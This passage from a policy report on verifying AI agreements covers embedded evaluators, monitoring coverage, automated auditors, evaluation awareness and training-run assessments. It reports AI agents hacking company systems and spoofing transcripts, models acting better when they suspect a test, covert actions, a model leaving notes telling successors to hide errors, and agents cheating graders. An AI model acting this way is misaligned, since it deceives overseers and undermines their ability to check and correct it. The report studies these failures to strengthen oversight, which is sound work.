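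Some of the records were also false. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Commitments don't help with a transcript that was false from the start. A careful reader may catch some fakes, but comparing the transcripts with records that the agents could not alter, such as network logs on a separate machine, is safer.

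The investigators did not notice any lies from GPT-5.6 Sol, the tool they used, but were not confident that they would have detected them, according to Mother Jones. Greenblatt saw no strong reason to think the agents helping him would sabotage the work, but he expects that investigators of future incidents won't be able to assume this.

People can estimate an upper limit on the rate of such errors by reading a random sample themselves. Suppose the AI reader calls almost all of the 70,000 messages and files harmless, and a person then reads 300 of those at random and agrees each time. If 1 percent of them were really harmful, the chance of drawing 300 harmless ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The person can therefore be fairly confident that less than 1 percent of the items the AI reader called harmless are harmful. At a minute per item, this takes five hours. But 1 percent of 70,000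 is 700, more than enough messages to plan an attack, so the investigators would still need other ways to search for harmful ones.

OpenAI also limited the investigation to the week of the attack, according to The Indian Express, although the agents had been hacking through its systems for two months. OpenAI's own report covers the whole period in less depth. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. The limit on scope was probably more serious than the removals, because investigators can't use AI to find evidence in records they don't have.

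METR has since argued for much deeper investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, it wants outsiders to answer questions such as whether agents colluded or deceived people, which safeguards were active, and whether particular training runs had taught the behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Better tools would help, but Chen, Rabanser and colleagues point out in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that the tools evaluators now use to read agent records also need to be evaluated.

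### What embedded evaluators asked for

After the attack, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. Within a week of Altman's pledge on 12 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed a public letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It sets out five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent. AI companies do not own them, do no other significant business with them, and do not make payment depend on what they find.
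2. Each company admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them report their disagreements.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only for a limited time and only to protect important interests, such as security and customers' privacy.
4. The company cannot punish evaluators for an unflattering conclusion, for example by suing them or ending their funding.
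5. Evaluators have the same access as highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, appears to conflict with the first condition. Accenture has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic will also pay Accenture for the work. These ties give Accenture a commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy, though it may still do a good job. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

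### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. The terms differ a good deal between assessors. The table combines OpenAI's descriptions, as Mowshowitz quotes them, with Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and UA.News' account of Apollo's access in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

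| Assessor | Question | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, six people for four months | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards notice? | Selected models, relevant code and data, training results with available reasoning | Agreed claims, models and periods only; OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal during training? | Models and systems, which it analyses with its own platform | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
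| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce misbehaviour that OpenAI's checks missed? | Model versions, samples of their work and monitoring records from that run | One training run, and a narrower study than METR had proposed |
| Transluce, six weeks | How good are OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour? | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts, including raw reasoning | It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

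OpenAI says that assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She also thinks only two of the four can really talk to employees. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list approaches its assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally.

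The critics are right that this isn't employee-level access. The missing messages are a particular problem for anyone using AI to check a semantic rule, because code and job records show what an experiment did, but researchers are more likely to explain its purpose in a message to a colleague. The restriction on interviews makes this worse, since an AI search produces leads and asking the people involved is often the quickest way to check them.

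The agreements still improve on what OpenAI offered a year earlier. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required testers to get written approval before publishing anything, and they made the contract's terms confidential. The assessors can now explain their terms publicly. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may say how the redactions affect its conclusions. If OpenAI will not confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report that too.

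The ban on publishing results about internal models is a more serious weakness, because companies use their newest models internally before anyone outside can test them. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee has some authority over the company, but a government or a rival company would have to trust it to act on the findings.

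### Whose AI searches the files

The published terms are less clear about which AI tools the assessors may run. Transluce can use "some of our own tooling and evaluations" on the models OpenAI provides. Transluce makes Docent, a tool for analysing the behaviour of AI agents, but its terms do not specify whether it may run Docent on OpenAI's transcripts. METR can choose its own searches, analyses and experiments within the one training run. OpenAI will give Apollo the tools and computing power it needs for independent testing. According to Mother Jones, METR has said it would ideally have broader access, including the training code and infrastructure that an employee studying the same question would have.

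An assessor could use one of three kinds of AI model to read a developer's files. The developer's own model is likely to be the most capable and can work without any data leaving the building, but it may be lenient towards the work of similar models, or the developer may have trained it to be lenient. A rival company's model avoids those problems but usually runs on the rival's servers, so the assessor would have to send the files there. An open model, which anyone can download and run, can work on a machine inside the building but may miss more.

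An assessor could reasonably run both the company's model and an open one on the same records, then have a person read the items on which the models disagree. The company would need to supply enough computing power for this, and the agreement would have to specify who can see the assessor's searches. If the company can see them on its own network, it may have time to prepare an explanation or remove the evidence.

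### Summarising thousands of conversations at once

Developers can also release summaries of their private records. Anthropic described an early method, Clio, in December 2024. It was designed to show what people use Claude for without requiring Anthropic's staff to read their conversations. It works roughly as follows:

1. A language model reads each conversation and notes a few features, such as the topic and what the user wanted, leaving out personal details.
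2. Software groups conversations with similar notes.
3. A language model writes a title and a short description for each group.
4. The system discards groups that contain too few conversations or users, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.
5. Staff browse the descriptions and the size of each group.

An AI inspector could do the same with agent logs. It might sort sessions into groups such as "repairs to data-loading code" or "experiments comparing training methods" and count the sessions in each group every month. If the count for experiments comparing training methods grew from 200 in March to 4,000 in September, the verifying party would learn that agents were doing far more research without learning anything about the methods.

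Such a summary is poor at catching individual violations. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 experiments, ten of them without approval, and the system protects privacy by hiding any group with fewer than 50 members. The ten unapproved experiments will either disappear or be absorbed into larger groups. To find them, an investigator needs to search individual transcripts and open the originals. Group titles can also reveal secrets, such as a laboratory's use of a new training method. The parties could avoid this by agreeing on a fixed list of categories beforehand, but the system would then be less likely to reveal anything unexpected.

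### Evidence from a company's own monitors

A developer may already use AI to monitor its agents. Typically, a second model reads a record of an agent's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, and sends anything suspicious to a human. The companies that signed the White House accord have promised to monitor whether their systems follow human intentions, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). If a monitor works well, an inspector can test it and examine its alerts instead of reading every log.

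A company may advertise its coverage, which is the share of agent activity that the monitor reads. Coverage alone says little about whether a violation would come to light. Let c be the coverage, d the monitor's detection rate on what it reads, and r the chance that a person opens an alert and recognises the problem. The chance that a violation reaches someone who understands it is:

**c × d × r**

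With 95 percent coverage, an 80 percent detection rate and people who deal properly with half the alerts, the chance is 38 percent. Raising coverage to 99.9 percent raises it only to 40 percent. Hiring people to read the other alerts would help much more.

The unmonitored activity is also unlikely to be typical. A company might monitor its coding agents closely but not its training runs or a new research cluster, where the riskiest behaviour could occur. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI's agents spent two months hacking through systems without anyone realising. An outsider would therefore need several figures besides coverage.

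| Figure | Why an outsider needs it |
|---|---|
| Coverage by type of work, with a list of excluded systems | A high average can hide an unmonitored research cluster |
| Detection rate on planted violations | It shows whether the monitor recognises a problem when it reads one |
| Number of alerts, and how many a person reviewed | A monitor has little effect if nobody reads its alerts |
| Time from an action to an alert | An alert two weeks late can't stop an attack |
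| Which agents can alter the logs | The monitor may be reading a false account |

The number of incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how closely a company monitors its agents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A company with no reported incidents might have safer agents or not be looking for incidents. Counting incidents also gives companies a reason to look less carefully, so an agreement should penalise poor monitoring more heavily than honest reports.

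Outsiders have begun to test the monitors. METR has run one stress test of OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI has provisionally agreed to another. METR will also see monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can look for misbehaviour that the monitors missed.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index sorts work by level of automation. At level AL4, Claude "leads" the work under human supervision. Anthropic reported that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, and acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings.

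This is one of the first published measurements of the activity that a limit on automated research would restrict. It is also an example of an AI reading internal records to answer a question that requires judgment, because what counts as "leading" a piece of work is open to interpretation. But an agreement could not use the figure as it stands, because the company being measured chose the definition, the records and the rater.

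The share of work that Claude leads depends on the unit used to measure it. Suppose a team finishes ten tasks. Claude leads seven that take an hour each, and people lead three that take 31 hours each. Claude has led 70 percent of the tasks but only 7 percent of the hours. Weighting the tasks by computing power would give another figure. If a limit were based on the number of tasks, a company could stay under it by dividing human work into many small tasks or combining Claude's tasks into a few large ones. Negotiators would therefore need to fix the unit first and have outsiders apply it.

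The rater's errors also affect the result. Let p be the true share of work that Claude leads, s the share of that work the rater correctly recognises, and f the share of other work that it wrongly credits to Claude. The measured share is:

**s·p + f·(1 − p)**

If the same rater used the same standard in both months, the February result shows that it wrongly credited Claude with no more than about 1 percent of other work. If it also recognised 80 percent of the work Claude led, the true share in August would be about 32 percent, higher than the 26 percent Anthropic reported. If it had instead wrongly credited Claude with 20 percent of other work, the true August share would be only 10 percent, but the rater would then have reported about 20 percent in February even if Claude had led nothing.

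So a constant bias towards Claude can't explain the rise. The rise could still come from a change in the rater or its instructions, or from work becoming harder to classify because people and Claude were doing more of it together. To check the first possibility, Anthropic could have one fixed version of the rater rescore the February and August records.

### Checks that would make the index usable

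The most direct check would be to have researchers rate a random sample of records, drawn by an outsider, without seeing Claude's ratings or the dates. A sample of 400 is enough to estimate a share near 26 percent to within about 4 percentage points. The raters would need to read the records themselves, because a summary written by Claude might already contain the judgement they were supposed to check.

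The percentage of ratings on which Claude and the humans agree would be misleading. If two raters each picked 26 percent of the records at random as led by Claude, they would still agree 62 percent of the time, mostly on records that neither picked. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If Claude and the humans agreed on 90 percent of the records, kappa would be about 0.74, which is fairly good. In February, when the share was about 1 percent, chance agreement would have been 98 percent, so even a very high raw agreement rate would have been almost uninformative.

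A model from another company could rate far more records than people could. If it disagreed with Claude mainly by giving Claude less credit, Anthropic's rating would look biased. If the two agreed, they might still be making the same mistakes, so some human ratings would still be needed. The other model would have to read Anthropic's research records, which Anthropic would probably refuse to send to a competitor. But Anthropic might allow the model to run in a sealed machine and return only the ratings.

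Anthropic would also have to commit to each month's records in advance. An outsider would have to check that the records covered all research work, because it would be easier to lower the index by leaving out a heavily automated team than by misleading the rater.

Other measurements could show whether a reported change is plausible. For example, if an index stayed at 10 percent while a company's researchers stopped designing experiments, the index would be flawed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers spend their time, how much of a company's research budget goes to capital, and how often AI systems subvert their overseers. Payroll and spending records are useful because companies keep them for other reasons, and accountants already know how to audit them.

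Asking staff is less reliable than reading these records. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report used an employee survey to argue that its models posed very little risk from automated research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and thought the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion about risk because of other evidence, but would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone.

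METR's later work at Anthropic is the closest thing to an independent check on the trend. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw performance data on released and unreleased models, computing and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Its estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. These findings support the direction of Anthropic's index but not its figure of 26 percent, because METR estimated the speed of progress, while the index measures the share of work that Claude leads.

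Outsiders cannot examine most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, and notes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. METR's access still led to a finding that Anthropic might not have volunteered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but says they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

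A reliable index would help an inspector check the rule on human approval. Suppose a laboratory runs 20,000 experiments a month and reports that AI designed 26 percent of them, or 5,200. If 20 researchers approve them over 20 working days, each must review 13 a day, which takes six and a half hours at half an hour per review. If the logs show that the same researchers spent most of their day in meetings, many of the approvals were probably not real reviews, and the inspector can read those first.

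## Using AI to test the models themselves

Some rules depend on how a model would behave, which can't be determined from records of a laboratory's activities. Suppose two states agree that no laboratory may release a model, or let it run AI experiments, until it passes tests for hidden misbehaviour. Logs can show that the laboratory ran the tests, but the verifying party also needs to know whether the tests would have detected misbehaviour, whether the model that passed is the one now in use, and whether the laboratory acted on the results. It can answer the second question by comparing fingerprints of the tested model and the one in use. Transluce plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

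Inspectors would also need some of this evidence to check compliance with the rule that a human must approve every AI-designed experiment. AI agents write many of the logs that inspectors would read, and a model willing to deceive its developer could falsify them.

OpenAI recommends that reports on outside evaluations specify which claim the test was designed to support. Apollo Research's pilot at the company is a good example. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess, all of them about subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions:

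1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

### How an automated auditor works

An automated auditor is an AI system that tests another AI model by questioning it, running it in scenarios or examining its internals. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained a model to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. They then set an auditor to work on it without saying what was wrong. An audit of this kind is a loop:

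1. The auditor forms a hypothesis from a clue. In this case a tool made the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and the invented users kept claiming to work for Anthropic. Perhaps the model treated Anthropic's staff differently.
2. It creates a scenario to test the hypothesis, such as requests for feedback from people at several AI companies.
3. It talks to the model, or runs tools on it, and keeps the transcript.
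4. The auditor or a second model scores the transcript for signs of the suspected fault.
5. The auditor refines its hypothesis and tries again, for example to find out whether the favouritism extends to Anthropic's other employees.
6. It reports what it thinks is wrong.

In a 2025 exercise, four human teams examined a model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective, and three identified the objective. A team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer, so in July 2025 Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic replaced the teams with AI agents, which can repeat it as often as researchers like. In October 2025 Anthropic researchers released Petri, an open-source auditor that expands a short written instruction into a long conversation with the model under test, then scores the transcript for how concerning and how bizarre the model's behaviour was.

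Developers now run such tests on one another's models. In summer 2026, Anthropic tested at least 14 models from six companies in simulated scenarios (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers checked whether the models would carry out harmful requests and whether they would cause harm for motives of their own.

### Models with planted faults

Researchers need models with known faults to measure an auditor's skill. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 faults in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and a habit of cheating on impossible programming problems. They planted each fault in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

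The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It examined each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tools available to the auditor | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that pushes the model's internals towards honesty | 22.3% |
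| Conversation, plus forcing the first words of the model's replies, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus making the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus making the model continue raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |

The helper is a second AI model that writes many varied prompts for the technique. Without it, the three techniques were no better than ordinary conversation. The auditor never tried to make the model continue raw text in two-thirds of the runs where it could have. An agreement that gives auditors the right to use a tool may therefore achieve little unless someone also builds software that uses the tool well.

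The way the researchers planted a fault affected the success rate even more than the choice of tool did. Having models continue raw text exposed 87 percent of the faults learned from documents when the models had received the weaker training against confession. With faults learned from conversations and the stronger training against confession, the average success rate across all tools was 22 percent, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which kind of planted fault is more like one that arises by accident in a frontier model. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones, because planting them changes only a small part of the model.

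Petri's poor results were due as much to the experiment's setup as to Petri itself. The researchers used its first version with the default instructions, which mostly create opportunities for serious sabotage. The auditor also relied too heavily on Petri's summaries and questioned the model about a third as often as usual. Yet the auditor was much better with Petri at identifying models that agree with users who are wrong, succeeding in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without it.

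Access to a model's internals had mixed results. One tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks the model's internal activity into recognisable features, such as "AI governance". It helped the auditor find a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs on one model, compared with 1 of 16 in ordinary conversation. But using a helper and forcing the first words of the model's replies revealed the same bias in 15 of 16 runs, without looking inside the model. Overall, the tools that read or change internals raised the success rate from 40 to 47 percent on the easiest group of models and lowered it slightly on models trained more strongly not to confess. These results are a poor reason to refuse evaluators access to internals, because a more capable auditor might make better use of the tools.

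The benchmark does not measure false findings. All 56 models have a planted fault, so the auditor is never tested on a clean model, and a successful run can include nine wrong guesses. The obvious way to improve a weak auditor is to run it more often, but this also produces more wrong guesses. If an auditor has a 1 in 16 chance of finding a fault in each run, and the runs are independent, 16 runs give it a 64 percent chance of finding the fault at least once. Those runs also produce 160 guesses, and somebody has to work out which are right. Before two states relied on such an auditor, they would need to test it on clean models too and require a transcript for every fault it reports.

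These success rates also cannot be compared with the human result, in which three of four teams succeeded, because those teams all examined the same model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another exercise in which talking to the models was not enough to identify the ones that were deliberately doing badly on tests.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported rates of 1 to 2 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 percent for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some of these models searched for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader wanted. Apollo Research assessed Meta's Muse Spark in May 2026 and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had yet observed (*Scheming research*).

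The best evidence that results are distorted when models suspect they are being tested comes from an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo, described in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). The researchers trained two models to follow a written rule against covert actions, such as lying or deliberately failing a test. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. But the models also wrote more often that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks from a model's reasoning and rarer when they inserted them. So some of the improvement may have occurred because the models thought they were being tested.

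The effect on a clean result can be large. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, and let t and u be its rates of misbehaviour when it does and does not suspect one. The test records:

**a·t + (1 − a)·u**

Suppose a model suspects a test in 90 percent of runs and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 4 percent of the others. The test will record a misbehaviour rate of 0.4 percent. When the model is doing real work and suspects nothing, the rate will be 4 percent, ten times as high. An evaluator can't simply correct for this, because estimates of how often a model suspects a test usually depend on what it writes in its reasoning, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it there.

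One response is to make tests more realistic. Google DeepMind's *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* gives models coding work that includes an opportunity to pursue goals such as gaining power or avoiding oversight. Another response is to measure test recognition alongside behaviour. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did this with four models in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. A verifying party that receives a clean result could then at least see how often the model had probably guessed it was being tested.

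Test results also go out of date. In the experiment with o3 and o4-mini, further training aimed only at performance brought some of the deception back. An agreement that makes release depend on a test should therefore require a new test whenever the model's fingerprint changes.

### What training records add

A scheming model, one that pursues its own aims while hiding them from its developers, might pass every test of its finished version. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that such a model can escape detection only if it judges well when to scheme and its reasoning is too obscure for people to follow. Earlier in training, its judgment may have been worse or its reasoning easier to follow. Apollo therefore wants outsiders to examine the training run as well as the finished model, and it divides this work into three levels of access.

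The simplest method is to test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Suppose that a model conceals an error in 2 percent of its answers early in training, 15 percent halfway through, and none at the end. A test of the finished model would find no concealed errors. An evaluator who also tested the checkpoints would see the rise and fall, and would ask whether training removed the habit or taught the model to hide it better.

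To answer that, the evaluator needs the training data, including the tasks, the model's attempts and their scores. If graders gave high marks to attempts that concealed errors, training rewarded concealment. The data can also reveal that a model was coached for a test. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports an example from John Steidley of the nonprofit Palisade Research, in which a model does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down. Only the training data and test logs can show whether the developer trained the model to pass that test.

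The third level is a record of what the developer's staff noticed during training and what they changed in response. Each change may be sensible, but if staff keep responding to alarming reasoning by training the model further on nicer-looking reasoning, the finished model's reasoning will look harmless whether or not its aims have improved.

An AI inspector could do much of the work of reading training data. Apollo suggests an evaluator could send the developer instructions for a language model, which would score every item of training data for signs of scheming. The developer would return the scores and perhaps the highest-scoring examples, so the evaluator would never hold the full dataset. Apollo concedes that the evaluator will almost certainly need some raw data to write good instructions. The evaluator would also need commitments to the data.

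Apollo plans to do these assessments itself, so it would benefit if they became standard practice. It also says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training. But its case doesn't depend on certainty, because the assessments can run alongside training, so they need not delay a release, and the records they use are the only direct evidence of what training rewarded.

### What Apollo could establish at OpenAI

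Each of the four claims about subversion requires different evidence, and an automated auditor can support some better than others.

| Claim | What an automated auditor could examine | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave no incentive for subversion | Training tasks, scores, reasoning and checkpoints, searched for rewarded concealment | That no incentive arose from thousands of tasks that each look harmless |
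| Strong tests do not bring it out | The model's behaviour in thousands of scenarios | That the model would behave as well where it did not suspect a test |
| No attempts during internal use | Agent logs, and alerts from OpenAI's monitors | That nothing happened in unmonitored work, or that an apparent mistake was really a mistake |
| The reasoning would be detectable | How often monitors catch examples of subversive reasoning planted in transcripts | That a subversive model would write its reasoning down in plain language |

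Only the claim about internal use avoids evaluation awareness almost entirely, because the model is doing real work. The claim can also become quite strong. Suppose OpenAI's monitors catch 80 percent of planted attempts and have never flagged a real one. If there had been two real attempts, the chance of missing both would be 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. This assumes that the monitors read all the work and that real attempts resemble the planted ones, but a patient model would make its attempts different.

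The claim about detectable reasoning may become harder to support over time. In the experiment with o3 and o4-mini, the models sometimes reasoned in odd private terms that the researchers couldn't interpret.

Apollo and OpenAI are already arguing about whether Apollo has the evidence it needs. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that in early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI was treating part of one model's training as the whole scope of the assessment. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said the assessors have the company's largest reinforcement learning run, its transcripts and its monitors, and that Apollo can ask for more. Neither has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused.

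If Meinke is right, the limit would make it impossible to check some of the claims, but not others. Records of one training run are good evidence about what that run rewarded, but they contain nothing about what finished models did while working for OpenAI's staff. The research group Nightingale expects Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Apollo is free to do so, since its two planned reports will list the questions it couldn't assess.

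An agreement would have to specify what happens after such an answer. In February 2026, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. A rule that forbids release only after a failed test would have allowed the model's release, while a rule that requires a pass would have blocked it. Under the stricter rule, an evaluator can block a release by not finishing its assessment, so the parties would need a deadline and a second evaluator.

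### AI systems that repair known faults

AI systems can already fix some faults as well as look for them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known faults in small open models, including deception, flattery of users' opinions and vulnerability to prompt injection. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying each one for about half an hour on a single chip, and comparing scores.

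The best methods reduced all ten faults, and the improvement carried over to a test that the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked towards only one test, the improvement didn't carry over. A developer that repairs its model until it passes a single agreed test may therefore have fixed very little. An evaluator should withhold some tests from the developer for this reason.

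The agents also beat 28 experienced safety researchers, who submitted ideas for seven of the faults. Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. The agents also knew which fault to fix and how it would be measured. Discovering a fault that nobody has described is much harder, and the experiment provides no evidence that the agents could do it.

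A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents copied the format of a test into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. The researchers reported no methods from these attempts. But Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cheating, so the 2.4 percent includes only cheating that the model recognised in copies of itself.

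### When a model works on its own tests

In a test closer to what AI companies may soon do routinely, the same researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65 percent on an alignment score from Petri. The version Anthropic released, after full alignment training, scored 72 percent.

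These scores are weaker evidence than they look, because Sonnet 5 used Petri's scores to decide which data to keep. In the work on small models, Petri played no part in choosing the methods, so it could serve as an independent check. Once an AI system has trained a model to score well on an automated audit, a high score no longer shows much about behaviour the audit doesn't test for.

The researchers let Sonnet 5 supply training data but not change the training method. They rejected any data that made another fault worse, made the model refuse harmless requests, or made it better at recognising tests. For the small models, they also kept one test inaccessible to the agents and required each agent to describe its method before seeing the result. These are sensible safeguards for anyone who gives an AI system access to its own tests, and a company could disclose whether it uses them without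 revealing much.

The danger increases if a model helps to build or repair the tests that it or its successor must pass. It could write scenarios that the successor will recognise, or fix a faulty grader but also make it more lenient. According to OpenAI findings reported by UA.News, GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave notes advising its future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users. Models may also be very good at undermining research if they try. In February 2026 Apollo found that GPT-5.3-Codex scored near-perfectly on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research, and outperformed the humans it was compared with. Because those tests measure ability rather than willingness, Souly and colleagues test whether models working as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory actually sabotage safety work.

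Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that even without sabotage, honest AI systems could produce safety research with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Much of this research has no clear test of success, so the developer could be confident that an unsafe model was safe.

Planted faults offer a partial check on both problems. After a model has revised a test, the evaluator can run the old and new versions on a set of other models with known faults, which the model that revised the test has never seen. If the old version caught 40 of 50 faults and the new one catches 25, the revision has weakened the test, and the evaluator can tell this without knowing whether the cause was sabotage or a mistake. The check works only for the kinds of fault that someone has thought to plant.

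## Checking public disclosures against outside evidence

Every method so far depends on the inspected party giving access to a data centre, a set of records or a model. A verifying party can also learn a good deal without permission, from satellite pictures, building permits, sales records and the developer's own publications. Arms controllers use the term "national technical means", which *Verification methods for international AI agreements* defines as methods that need little or no access from the country under suspicion. These methods are weaker than an inspection, and Baker and colleagues count satellite images and open sources only as supplements to their six layers. But a state that refuses inspectors can't easily block these methods, and they are one of the few ways to look for undeclared sites.

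### Three streams of information

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, already combines evidence of this kind. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 of its tools and asked which would work for AI. The agency draws on three streams of information:

- what a state reports, such as an itemised list of the nuclear material at each plant
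- what the agency's own inspectors find and measure
- everything else, including news, scientific papers, social media posts and tips from other states

About once a year, analysts compare the streams of information about each state and decide whether it is keeping its obligations. A state that leaves a plant out of its report must also hide it from inspectors and keep it out of trade figures, company announcements and research papers.

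For AI, Krawec suggests combining developers' voluntary disclosures, measurements and inspections by third parties, and open sources. She considers a public database of open sources the most feasible, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent. She rates mandatory lists of the hardware in each data centre as the least feasible of the three tools she discusses in detail, since no international body exists to demand them. There are no AI inspections between rival states yet either, so a verifying state can only compare what the other side says with what it can find out for itself.

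### Where AI does the work

The IAEA already uses AI in a modest role to sort open sources. Its Open Source Information System collects new web material twice a day that matches a list of nuclear keywords. Software labels each item with the country, the facility and the stage of nuclear fuel production, and AI ranks the items by predicted relevance. Analysts then confirm or discard the items and correct wrong labels, which takes each analyst between five minutes and an hour a day.

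A language model could do more of the work in a database about AI. Take an invented case in which a Chinese company publishes a list of its data centres in English, and a provincial office has issued a permit for a building that is not on the list:

1. **Translation.** The model translates the permit.
2. **Extraction.** It copies the owner, address, date and permitted power supply into a table, with the sentence that each came from.
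3. **Matching.** It finds that the owner is a subsidiary of the company, and that the subsidiary appears under a different spelling in a reseller's chip sales.
4. **Image analysis.** An image classifier examines satellite pictures of the address for cooling and power equipment.
5. **Flagging.** The model compares the result with the published list and reports that a building seems to be missing.

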